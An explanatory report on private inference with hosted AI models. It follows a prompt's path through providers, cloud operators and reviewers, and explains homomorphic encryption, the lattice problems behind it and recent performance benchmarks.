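# Private inference on hosted AI models: what encryption, secure hardware and local models can and cannot do

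## Who can read a prompt sent to a hosted model

Private inference means using an AI model on someone else's computers without the people who run those computers being able to read the question or the answer. Inference is running a trained model on an input to produce an output. For frontier models, the most capable of the day, it almost always happens in a data centre, because their developers sell access but don't release the models themselves. The user's prompt goes to the company's servers, and the answer comes back. In September 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*), and some of them type things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a lawyer.

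Four kinds of technique aim to keep prompts private. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. Enclaves are parts of a processor, or whole virtual machines, whose memory the hardware hides from whoever runs the machine. Local models run on the user's own hardware. How useful each technique is depends on whom it stops from reading prompts they could otherwise read. Without any of these techniques, those who can read a prompt usually include the provider and the operator. The provider offers the model as a service, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. The operator runs the machines, and may be the provider itself or a cloud company that rents them out.

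### The path of one prompt

Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft settlement letter into a chatbot and asks it to make the second paragraph firmer. The letter names the client and the lowest amount the client would accept.

On the lawyer's laptop the letter is plaintext, meaning unencrypted data, so anyone with the unlocked laptop can read it. The law firm can also read it if the account belongs to the firm, because OpenAI's *US privacy policy* allows administrators of a business account to access its users' content.

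The browser then encrypts the letter with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the same protocol that protects online banking, and sends it. The browser and server agree on a temporary key, and everything between them travels as ciphertext, which is unreadable without that key. This encryption in transit prevents the owner of the café Wi-Fi, the internet provider and a state that taps the line from reading the letter.

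Encrypting the connection does not hide how much data passes, or when. Chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and the size of each encrypted piece tracks the size of the text inside. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested whether someone who can see only the encrypted traffic could pick out conversations on one topic, whether money laundering is ever legal. For many of the models tested, the attack scored above 98% on a standard measure of detection. The paper also simulated surveillance of 10,000 conversations, one of them on the topic. For many models, the attack could catch between 5% and 50% of the target conversations with no false alarms. These catch rates are projections from the paper's own test data, and real traffic is messier. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have since deployed protections. OpenAI pads its responses with random text of varying length,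 and Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own Azure service too small to matter in practice.

Encryption in transit protects a prompt only until the connection ends, which can be before the prompt reaches OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, dated July 2026, includes Cloudflare, a contractor whose servers stand between websites and their visitors. The listing covers the business versions of ChatGPT and the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model. OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt API requests sent to its American and European addresses inside the chosen region. On that route, a Cloudflare computer is the first outside the law firm to hold the letter in plaintext.

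From there the letter goes to a machine with graphics processors, which do the model's arithmetic. OpenAI lists six outside companies that supply such infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. The letter has to be readable here because the model turns its words into numbers and puts them through billions of multiplications, and an ordinary processor multiplies numbers exactly as they are stored in memory. During the computation, the letter and the unfinished answer sit in the machine's main memory and graphics memory. Anyone with the deepest level of control over the machine can in principle copy them. That might be an engineer at the provider, an administrator at the cloud company, an intruder who has stolen the privileges of either, or one of the two companies acting under a court order.

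Encryption in use protects data during computation, and ordinary services do not offer it. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises TLS for data in transit and AES-256, a standard cipher, for data at rest, meaning stored on disk. Neither covers data during computation. Anthropic also promises its consumer users encryption in transit and at rest. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk, but it does little against the service itself, which normally has the use of the key and decrypts the stored prompt whenever it needs to.

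The service keeps some data after it has answered. It stores the intermediate numbers it computed from the lawyer's letter so that the model doesn't have to work through the whole letter again for a follow-up question. OpenAI may hold these numbers, encrypted, on the graphics machines for up to 24 hours. It also keeps logs to catch misuse for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. By default these can contain the prompt, the response and the results of classifiers, which are automated programs that score text for signs of abuse. A month of logs would give an intruder more than a few seconds of memory would. In OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the company as one of the most targeted organisations in the world, by both criminal groups and state intelligence services.

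People also read some of this text. When OpenAI's models flag content from the API or ChatGPT Business, the company may pass samples to moderators at TaskUs, in the Philippines, and Accenture, in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A letter that quotes a threat against the client might well be flagged. Anthropic employees cannot open consumer conversations by default, except when a user agrees to share a chat as feedback or when the company is enforcing its usage rules. Google's review is broader. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of chats to improve the product as well as to police it. In the notice, Google asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see, which comes close to asking lawyers not to submit a client's letter.

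Deletion policies have exceptions. OpenAI removes a deleted consumer chat within 30 days unless it has a security or legal reason to keep it. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default and keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, but it keeps a chat that a reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. A court can also suspend deletion, as a US federal court did in May 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. Some business customers can obtain zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses once the request is done. This removes most of the logs, but the prompt still passes through the provider's memory in plaintext.

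### Why end-to-end encryption does not carry over

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp solved what looks like the same problem with end-to-end encryption. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes how each user's device creates a secret key that never leaves it. The sender's device encrypts a message so that only the recipient's key can open it, and the company relays ciphertext it cannot read. Given the length of a message, no attacker with realistic computing power can guess anything about its content, not even its first letter, noticeably better than by chance. The encryption is not required to hide the length, and the Whisper Leak team used little more than lengths and timings.

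End-to-end encryption keeps a message private from the company that carries it, because only the recipient can decrypt it. When a lawyer sends a prompt to a hosted chatbot, the recipient is a model running on the provider's machines, so the provider can decrypt the prompt. A chatbot company could therefore advertise end-to-end encryption, truthfully in a narrow sense, and still be able to read every prompt.

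Knodel and colleagues therefore set a stricter test for AI features inside encrypted apps. Processing should happen on the user's device where possible. Otherwise, no third party must be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the content must be used only to fulfill that user's requests. An ordinary hosted chatbot fails this test because its provider can read the prompt, regardless of what the provider does with the text.

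In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encrypting chats but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*. Temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history, were likely to come first. Axios noted that OpenAI is itself the recipient of users' messages, and that features such as long-term memory depend on its access to user data. In November, while OpenAI was fighting a demand from the *New York Times* for 20 million chats, Stuckey wrote that the company's long-term roadmap included "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT", which would make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases might reach a small team of human reviewers.

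Client-side encryption means that the user's device encrypts data before sending it. This works well for stored history, since the server can hold ciphertext it cannot open. But the statement does not explain how a model on the server could answer a message that the server cannot read. It is also unclear how a human reviewer could examine a serious case in a conversation that OpenAI cannot access, unless the system lets some text out. Both problems have possible technical solutions, but Stuckey's letter described none.

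In October 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users locked chats, which are protected by a four-digit PIN. The lock hides a conversation from someone who borrows the phone or watches a shared screen. According to Tronco, it adds no end-to-end encryption and doesn't change OpenAI's retention periods, and locked chats in Enterprise workspaces still appear in the employer's compliance logs.

### Promises, contracts and barriers

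After the lawyer's letter leaves the laptop, nearly all of its protection depends on promises, and some promises are stronger than others. A policy is a public account of what a company does, and the company can change it. In June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping prompts to its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for no storage at all. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that less than three months later, after complaints from banks, law firms, hospitals and others, the company let eligible customers use its new model, Fable 5.1, without retention. Older models kept their old terms throughout, but a firm that wanted the best model that summer had to accept a rule it had not agreed to when it signed up.

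A contract is harder to change. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, in force since January 2026, obliges the company to process customers' personal data only on their instructions and makes it liable for its subcontractors. But OpenAI may depart from those instructions where the law requires, and it will tell the customer about a police request only where the law allows. The customer's ability to check compliance is also limited. It may audit once a year at its own expense, and in some cases OpenAI can provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. A breach would give the law firm a claim for damages, but the firm might never learn of it.

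A technical barrier prevents the company from reading the text, whatever its managers, a court or a thief with a staff password may later want. In *Encrypted ChatGPT?* (2025), Sacha Servan-Schreiber, whose company Tinfoil sells private AI chat, calls the usual arrangement "pinky-promise" privacy. Servan-Schreiber's useful point is that if users cannot check that a barrier is up, a court order or a rogue employee could take it down without their noticing, and they are back to trusting a promise. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in this argument, but Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy engineering team at OpenAI, makes a similar case for technical guarantees over policy alone in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

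Some products partly limit the provider's access. OpenAI lets large customers control the encryption keys for their stored data, and a customer who withdraws the key locks OpenAI out of that data. The lockout covers only stored data and can be delayed. According to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, the company's servers hold working keys in memory and check them against the customer's key system once an hour, so the service can still decrypt the data for up to an hour after a withdrawal.

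### Content, identity and the model that answers

Hiding who sent a prompt is different from hiding what it contains. Google partly hides the sender by detaching chats from users' accounts before contractors see them. That may be enough privacy for a question about a rash, but it does almost nothing for the settlement letter, because the client's name is in the text.

Neither kind of hiding lets the lawyer verify which model wrote the reply. TLS lets the browser confirm only that it has reached the right company's server. A provider could send the request to a cheaper or altered model, and the lawyer would have only the on-screen label to go by. Verifying the model takes evidence about the software itself, such as attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running.

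The provider also receives metadata about each message, such as which account sent it, from what internet address, when, and how long it was. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI collects ChatGPT users' internet addresses, the time of each request, device type, general location and payment details. For API customers, OpenAI treats account data, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", which may leave the region the customer has chosen for its content. Encrypting the content removes none of this metadata, and a provider needs some of it to route the answer and bill the customer. A long document sent from a law firm's account the night before a merger is announced may be informative even to someone who cannot read it. The choice of service can also be revealing. Knodel and colleagues give the example of a messaging app popular mainly with one political community, where having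 an account suggests a person's views.

### What the owner of the model wants

If the user's privacy were the only goal, the provider would send the model to the lawyer, who would run it in the office and send nothing out. Companies that publish open-weight models allow this by letting anyone download the weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. The owners of the leading frontier models do not, because the weights are most of what they have to sell. Anyone with a copy could run the model without paying, or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

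Owners also want to meter use and spot misuse, which is why they keep logs and run classifiers. They may also want to keep their serving software secret. Servan-Schreiber thinks this secrecy is the biggest obstacle to private AI at the closed companies, since outsiders can hardly verify code they can't see. That may overstate the problem, because a company could show its code to selected auditors, though users would then have to trust the auditors.

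Keeping the weights secret is the harder constraint. The answer depends on both the lawyer's letter, which the provider should not see, and the provider's weights, which the lawyer should not see. If either side shared its secret, the other could do the whole calculation alone on ordinary hardware.

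## How a server can compute on an encrypted prompt

Homomorphic encryption can avoid this conflict by letting the provider compute on a prompt it cannot read. The lawyer's laptop encrypts the letter with a key that never leaves the laptop. The provider keeps its weights on its own machines, adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, and returns an encrypted answer that only the laptop can decrypt. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry described the first scheme that could in principle run any computation on encrypted data, and researchers have since run language models using later schemes that built on it.

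The main obstacle is speed. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 such systems in *SoK* and found encrypted inference roughly ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference. They work at Duality Technologies, which sells privacy technology, so they have little reason to exaggerate the gap. Most of the slowdown comes from the small set of operations the encryption allows.

### A sum the server cannot read

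A toy version with small whole numbers shows the principle, though it is far too weak to protect anything. All the arithmetic is modulo 1000, which means keeping only the last three digits, so 1,124 becomes 124. The user picks a secret number, s = 7. To encrypt a digit m, the laptop picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = a·s + 100m + e

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To encrypt 2, suppose the laptop picks a = 31 and e = 3. Then b is 217 + 200 + 3 = 420, and the ciphertext is (31, 420). To encrypt 3, it picks a = 58 and e = −2, so b is 406 + 300 − 2 = 704, and the ciphertext is (58, 704).

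The server adds the two pairs part by part. The result is (89, 1124), or (89, 124) modulo 1000, and the server sends it back. The laptop multiplies 89 by the secret 7 to get 623, and subtracts that from 124. This leaves −499, which is 501 modulo 1000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 5.

The server has added 2 and 3 without access to either number, the sum or the secret. This works because adding two ciphertexts also adds their messages, random parts and errors.

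Cryptographers call the error e "noise", and the security depends on it. Without noise, someone who knew the messages encrypted in one or two ciphertexts could find s with school algebra. The toy scheme is insecure even with noise, because it has only a thousand possible secrets and a computer can try them all. Real schemes replace a and s with long lists of numbers. Recovering the secret list from many noisy equations is a problem called learning with errors, or LWE, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it at the sizes in use.

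Noise also limits how much the server can compute. In the sum above, the errors of 3 and −2 partly cancelled, leaving 1. If every error were 3, a sum of 17 ciphertexts would carry noise of 51, and the laptop would round to the wrong digit. Multiplying by a known number makes the noise grow faster. Suppose the server has to multiply the encrypted 2 by a model weight of 3. It triples both parts of (31, 420) to get (93, 260), which decrypts to 609. That still rounds to the right answer, 6, but the noise has grown from 3 to 9.

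### CKKS, levels and bootstrapping

Most work on encrypted language models uses CKKS, a scheme named after the initials of its four inventors. A CKKS user reads 501 as 5.01 and accepts the small error from the noise, instead of rounding it to 5 as in the toy example. Neural networks tolerate such errors well, and graphics processors also round their numbers.

CKKS also packs a list of numbers, often thousands, into one ciphertext. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes three operations the server can perform on these lists. It can add two lists position by position, multiply them position by position, or rotate a list, which shifts every number along and moves those at the end to the front. The server has to build every other computation from these three operations.

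The server needs rotation to combine numbers in different positions. Suppose the encrypted list is (2, 5, 1, 3) and the model's weights are (4, 1, 0, 2). The server needs the sum of the products, which is 8 + 5 + 0 + 6 = 19. Multiplying position by position gives (8, 5, 0, 6). Rotating this by two places gives (0, 6, 8, 5), and adding the two lists gives (8, 11, 8, 11). Rotating that result by one place and adding it to the unrotated version gives (19, 19, 19, 19). The calculation takes two rotations, and the server sees none of these numbers except its own weights.

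Multiplying two encrypted numbers together is harder than multiplying one by a known weight. In the toy example, the encrypted 2 and 3 become 203 and 298 once the laptop removes the random part. Their product is 60,494, which is 6 × 10,000 plus noise of 494. Each unit of the message now counts for 10,000 instead of 100. The server can restore the old scale by dividing everything by 100, which gives about 605, or 6.05. The modulus has to shrink by the same factor.

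The toy's modulus of 1000 is too small for this, so suppose it were 100 million. One multiplication and division reduces it to 1 million, and a second reduces it to 10,000. A third product would disappear, because each unit of the message counts for 10,000 in the product, and every multiple of 10,000 is zero modulo 10,000. This ciphertext therefore allows two multiplications in a row. Cryptographers say it starts with two levels and each multiplication uses one.

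A larger starting modulus provides more levels, but it makes every ciphertext bigger and every operation slower. The number of levels a computation needs depends on how many multiplications must happen one after another. The server can do a thousand multiplications in parallel using one level, and it can compute x⁸ in three levels by squaring three times.

Once the levels have run out, the server needs bootstrapping, the central idea of Gentry's 2009 work. Decryption is arithmetic, in which the laptop multiplies, subtracts and drops multiples of the modulus. The laptop can therefore send the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server can use that copy to carry out the steps of decryption. Because the key is encrypted, the result is a new ciphertext of the same value, with its levels restored. In CKKS, bootstrapping does not remove the inaccuracy that has built up in the value.

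Bootstrapping takes many operations and uses up levels, so the scheme must start with enough levels to have some left afterwards. According to Lim and colleagues, it often becomes the main bottleneck in encrypted language models. Rotating a ciphertext and multiplying two ciphertexts take the next most computation. Both produce a result that the user's key can't decrypt, so the server has to convert it to a form the key can decrypt, using extra key material from the laptop.

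### Fitting a transformer into additions and multiplications

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a list of numbers for each. Lim and colleagues note that existing encrypted systems leave this step to the user's device. The provider therefore has to hand over the lookup table, which is a small part of the model.

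The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets each token draw on information from the others, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Most of the arithmetic in both steps is matrix multiplication, which consists of sums of products like the 19 above, and homomorphic encryption can compute these directly. When the server multiplies the encrypted prompt by its own weights, only the prompt is encrypted. Attention also requires multiplying two encrypted matrices together, because both come from the prompt.

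The hard part is arranging a matrix within a packed list so that the server needs few rotations. One common arrangement reads the matrix diagonally, moving one step down and one step right each time and wrapping round at the edges. A matrix with rows 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12 becomes the list 1, 6, 11, 4, 5, 10 and so on. When both matrices are in this form, the server can compute their product in a single level.

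Some systems also save work by packing several prompts into one ciphertext. Lim and colleagues point out that this assumes either one user with many prompts at once or several users who share a key. A law firm might accept a shared key among its own staff, but strangers could not, because anyone with the key can decrypt everyone's prompts.

The rest of the transformer is harder to compute in CKKS, which has no division, no exponentials and no way to check whether a number is positive. Attention uses softmax to turn a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range, divides by a standard deviation. The feed-forward step uses GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive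 numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The server has to replace all three functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

For the exponential, a common method approximates e to the power x as (1 + x/128) to the power 128, which takes seven squarings. For x = 1 this gives 2.708, against a true value of 2.718. For division, Newton's method starts from a rough guess at 1/a and improves it by multiplying the guess by (2 − a × guess). With a = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, the next guesses are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.2499994. Each round takes two multiplications in a row. One softmax therefore uses fourteen levels, with seven for the squarings, six for three rounds of Newton's method and one for a final multiplication. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers with a softmax in each.

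Exponentials also cause precision problems, because they make large scores enormous and push low ones so close to zero that noise can obscure them. Designers reduce these problems by first subtracting a fixed amount, or an estimate of the largest score, from every score. They also have to guess in advance how large the encrypted numbers will get, because a polynomial approximates a curve well only over a limited range and the server can't see the numbers to check.

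Some designers avoid much of this computation by replacing softmax or normalisation with something simpler and retraining the model. The user then no longer gets the original model, which matters to a lawyer who chose a provider for the quality of a particular model. The changes would also mean extra work for the provider. Only 20% of the implementations that Al Badawi and colleagues surveyed run a standard model, without retraining or substitutions, while keeping the whole prompt encrypted.

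The evidence that faithful polynomials work is fairly good. Al Badawi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high on models from BERT-Tiny, a very small text classifier, up to Llama-3-8B. This contradicts earlier surveys, which concluded that homomorphic encryption could not feasibly handle these functions in modern models. But the software the team released with its survey runs only BERT-Tiny and the similarly small BERT-Mini.

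Newer designs try to reduce rotations and levels together. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the matrix products to need fewer rotations, and rebuilds softmax and normalisation to avoid encrypted comparisons and divisions. These changes cut bootstrapping by up to 46%. On BERT-Tiny, they made inference 1.4 times as fast as the best earlier systems, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5% on three standard tests. The speedup is useful but small compared with a ten-thousand-fold gap, and it was measured on a tiny model.

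### Writing the answer one token at a time

A chatbot's model produces a reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again to produce the next, so a reply of 300 tokens needs about 300 passes through the model. Under encryption, every pass requires another round of matrix products, polynomials and bootstrapping.

At the end of each pass the server holds encrypted scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the server or the laptop then has to choose the next token. The server could send the scores to the laptop, which would decrypt them, pick a token, encrypt it and send it back, but then the laptop has to take part throughout the reply. To write the whole reply alone, the server has to choose each token without seeing the scores or the choice. Early systems always took the token with the highest score, which requires slow comparisons of encrypted numbers. Lim and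 colleagues describe newer methods that choose at random in proportion to the scores, as chatbots usually do, and take less computation than finding the highest. Lim was the main developer of one of these methods, Hyperion.

Ordinary services store intermediate numbers from earlier tokens and reuse them. An encrypted service would have to do this without decrypting the numbers, and would have to look up each new token in the model's table without knowing which token it was. Researchers have not yet combined all of these pieces in one efficient system, and Lim and colleagues describe fully private text generation as an open challenge. Most of the published results they list are for a single pass through BERT-Base, a model of about 110 million parameters that reads text but does not write replies.

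### What the encryption guarantees

If the encryption is sound and the laptop keeps its key, the provider, the cloud operator and an intruder on the server can't read the letter or the answer. The lawyer does not have to trust a chip maker. The provider's misuse classifiers can't scan the text either.

The lawyer must still trust the encryption software on the laptop, which might come from the provider. The provider still receives the prompt's metadata. If the server runs one pass for each token, the provider can count the passes to estimate the answer's length.

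The encryption does not prove that the server ran the promised model. In the toy example, the server could add 100 to the second number before replying, and (89, 224) would decrypt to 6 instead of 5. The laptop could not detect the change. A provider that swapped in a cheaper model would likewise return a valid ciphertext. Other cryptographic methods can prove that a server carried out a particular computation, but CKKS does not include them, and they require additional computation.

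Sharing decrypted results can also expose the secret key. A decrypted CKKS result still contains the noise that protects the key. In 2021 the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that someone who sees both the ciphertexts and the exact numbers they decrypt to can recover the key. A user who keeps the raw numbers private is not exposed, but one whose laptop sends them elsewhere, for example in an error report to the provider, is at risk. Adding fresh random noise to a result before sharing it prevents the attack but makes the result somewhat less precise.

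### The lattice problems underneath

All of this depends on learning with errors (LWE) staying hard to solve. Cryptographers often picture LWE as the problem of finding the point nearest to a given spot in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* notes that LWE is the basis of both fully homomorphic encryption and most of the post-quantum algorithms chosen by NIST, the US standards agency. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the older cryptography on the internet.

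Plain LWE needs very large keys, so CKKS uses a more compact version called Ring-LWE. It replaces long random lists with polynomials, whose regular algebraic structure lets one polynomial represent a whole table of numbers. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use a related version called Module-LWE, which combines several smaller polynomials.

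An attacker may be able to exploit the structure. That happened to Gentry's original scheme, which rested on a different structured problem. Several years later, researchers found a fast quantum algorithm that breaks it. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that the proof of Ring-LWE's hardness gives little assurance, because it starts from an assumption about structured lattices that no expert would now rely on. That criticism of the proof is fair, but it does not show that Ring-LWE is easy, since a problem can be hard even when the argument for its hardness fails.

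On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, including a new quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Doubling the size of a problem multiplies a polynomial running time such as n³ by a fixed amount, here eight, and squares an exponential one such as 2ⁿ. The new algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Cryptographers had thought that the time needed to solve these problems grew much faster than this.

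Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told*, just before the papers came out, that the two problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Aaronson saw no imminent danger, partly because the attack needs a quantum computer and an impractical number of steps. After reading the main paper, Aaronson added that the cost also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of polynomials involved, so the practical effect may depend heavily on whether anyone can improve that part. Tsai (2026) reproduced this qualification in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

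The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel judged that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on NIST's standards, which are already far out of reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack's advantage appears only as the polynomials get longer, but both standards fix the length at 256 and use more polynomials for extra security. Writing for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan reached a similar view in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) and advised companies that already use the standards to do nothing for now.

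CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It also reported some reassuring results. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

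None of these judgments settles whether homomorphic encryption is secure. CIRG did not mention it, and the panel's cost estimates cover only ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards", but none of those standards is a homomorphic scheme. As recently as January, *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues, 2026) listed post-quantum security among the technique's benefits. The question matters most for text that must stay secret for decades, because a provider can store a ciphertext today and try to decrypt it later.

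In a joint statement with OpenAI that week, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not threaten NIST's post-quantum standards.

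## The cost of inference under encryption

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of the reply. It then makes a smaller pass for each later token. Researchers therefore quote two figures, the time to first token and the time per later token. Most published results for homomorphic encryption give only the time to first token.

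### Reading the prompt

Many researchers compare their systems with THOR (2025), which runs BERT-Base on 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Its reported time is 602 seconds on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. That is about 0.2 tokens read per second, since BERT-Base writes none. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 602 seconds is an estimate, made by adding up the times of separate parts.

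Cerium is software that spreads one encrypted calculation over several graphics processors. It ran BERT-Base in 66 seconds on a single A100, and in 8.8 seconds on eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. The prefill phase of Llama-3-8B with 128 encrypted tokens took 241 seconds on one B200 and 43 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one B200 completes the same prefill in about 0.02 seconds. Encryption made the model about 12,000 times slower on the same chip, close to the ten-thousand-fold gap that Al Badawi and colleagues found across the field.

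The times are falling quickly. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park et al., 2025) gives 295 seconds for an early version of Cerium running Llama-3-8B on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The version presented in September 2026 takes 62 seconds on the same hardware. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) reached 25.3 seconds, and 21.6 on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. Much of this progress comes from better software. TurboFHE ran THOR's own published program on one A100 in 24.6 seconds.

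Adding processors speeds up encrypted inference, but less than proportionally. TurboFHE automatically divides the calculation among processors, yet eight processors ran Llama-3-8B only about four times as fast as one. Many bootstrapping steps have to run one after another, so some processors sit idle.

The layout of the model's weights also has a large effect on running time. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, first adapted THOR's layout to Llama-3-8B and timed one layer. In the steps that multiply the encrypted prompt by the model's weights, the server spent 73% of its time converting the weights into a usable format. With a new layout that reuses converted weights, all 32 layers ran in 366 seconds on one H100, down from 1,652 seconds. That is slower than TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds on one H100, but the code is public.

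### Writing the answer

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an encrypted service to reuse stored values from earlier tokens, as ordinary services do. It estimates 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100, with a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. The estimate is the measured time for the steps of one layer, 3.02 seconds, multiplied by the model's 32 layers. Bootstrapping took 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds.

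Park and colleagues used eight RTX 4090 gaming cards and encrypted only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. They estimate 85 seconds to the first token and 33 seconds for each later one, based on timing the second of the model's 32 layers and multiplying. The estimates leave out the step that chooses the next token from the encrypted scores.

At those speeds, a 500-token answer (about 375 words) would take 85 seconds for the first token and 33 seconds for each of the other 499, or about 4 hours and 36 minutes in total. Based on Yu and colleagues' figure, the same answer would take more than 13 hours, though on a single processor.

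Jayashankar and colleagues give 0.02 seconds for a 128-token prefill in ordinary serving, without encryption. Each later token needs less work, but even at 0.02 seconds each, 500 tokens would take 10 seconds on one B200. The encrypted answer occupies eight cards for over four and a half hours, or about 37 card-hours. The comparison is rough because the cards differ.

In slides for the FHE.org 2026 conference, Park and colleagues reported much faster times on eight RTX 5090s, the next generation of gaming card, with 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second between tokens. A 500-token answer would take under nine minutes. The 1-second figure is hard to reconcile with their paper because it implies a 33-fold speedup in writing, while reading sped up less than sixfold. The paper's time for a single layer was also about 1 second, so the slide may show the time for one of the model's 32 layers,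 in which case the answer would still take hours.

### Results that cover part of a model

Some of the largest speedups apply to only one component of a model. *LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for a feed-forward block of BERT-Base from 5,378 seconds to 53.4, for a batch of up to 32 inputs. BERT-Base has 12 layers, and each also needs attention and normalisation, to which this hundredfold speedup does not apply. The 1.4-fold speedup that Guzelhan and colleagues reported covers a whole model, BERT-Tiny, but that model has only about four million parameters.

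*Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference* (Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou, 2026) reports up to 80 tokens a second on an ordinary Intel i9 processor, with text-generation accuracy of up to 98%. But the method encrypts only selected layers, and whoever computes the other layers can read the numbers that pass through them, so the result doesn't show that fully encrypted inference has closed the speed gap with unencrypted inference.

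Concrete ML, a library from the French company Zama, can split a model's computation between the server and the user's device. In the setup described in Zama's *Inference* documentation, the server computes only the linear layers, which multiply by the model's weights, and the device computes the rest, including attention. This keeps the prompt from the server and avoids the hardest encrypted steps, but the device has to take part in every layer for every token. Depending on the model, it exchanges about 2.2 to 18 megabytes with the server per token, or about 1.1 to 9 gigabytes for a 500-token answer. The device also handles intermediate values that a closed provider would normally keep to itself.

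### Accuracy

The usual measure of lost quality is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Most published figures come from running the model unencrypted with simulated encryption errors. Park and colleagues did this with two Llama models and found that, at the precision they chose, perplexity stayed at 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues also found no change, at 8.83. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, their model with simulated errors scored 71.57% and the original scored 71.32%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

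Fan and colleagues measured a slight loss, from 12.67 to 12.79, on eight short samples. In their table, the row for the model running under real encryption has the placeholder "XXX" instead of numbers.

Tests on truly encrypted runs are rarer. Jayashankar et al. ran BERT-Base under encryption, and it scored 69.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as the unencrypted model. They checked Llama-3-8B only with multiple-choice questions, because standard benchmarks don't fit in 128 tokens. You et al. decrypted the model's final internal numbers and found a relative error of 0.035%.

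Unusual text could cause larger errors if it pushes numbers outside the range the polynomials were built for. Fan and colleagues found that the ranges for encyclopedia articles and general web pages typically matched but differed at some positions in the model. Jayashankar and colleagues leave unusual and deliberately hostile inputs to future work.

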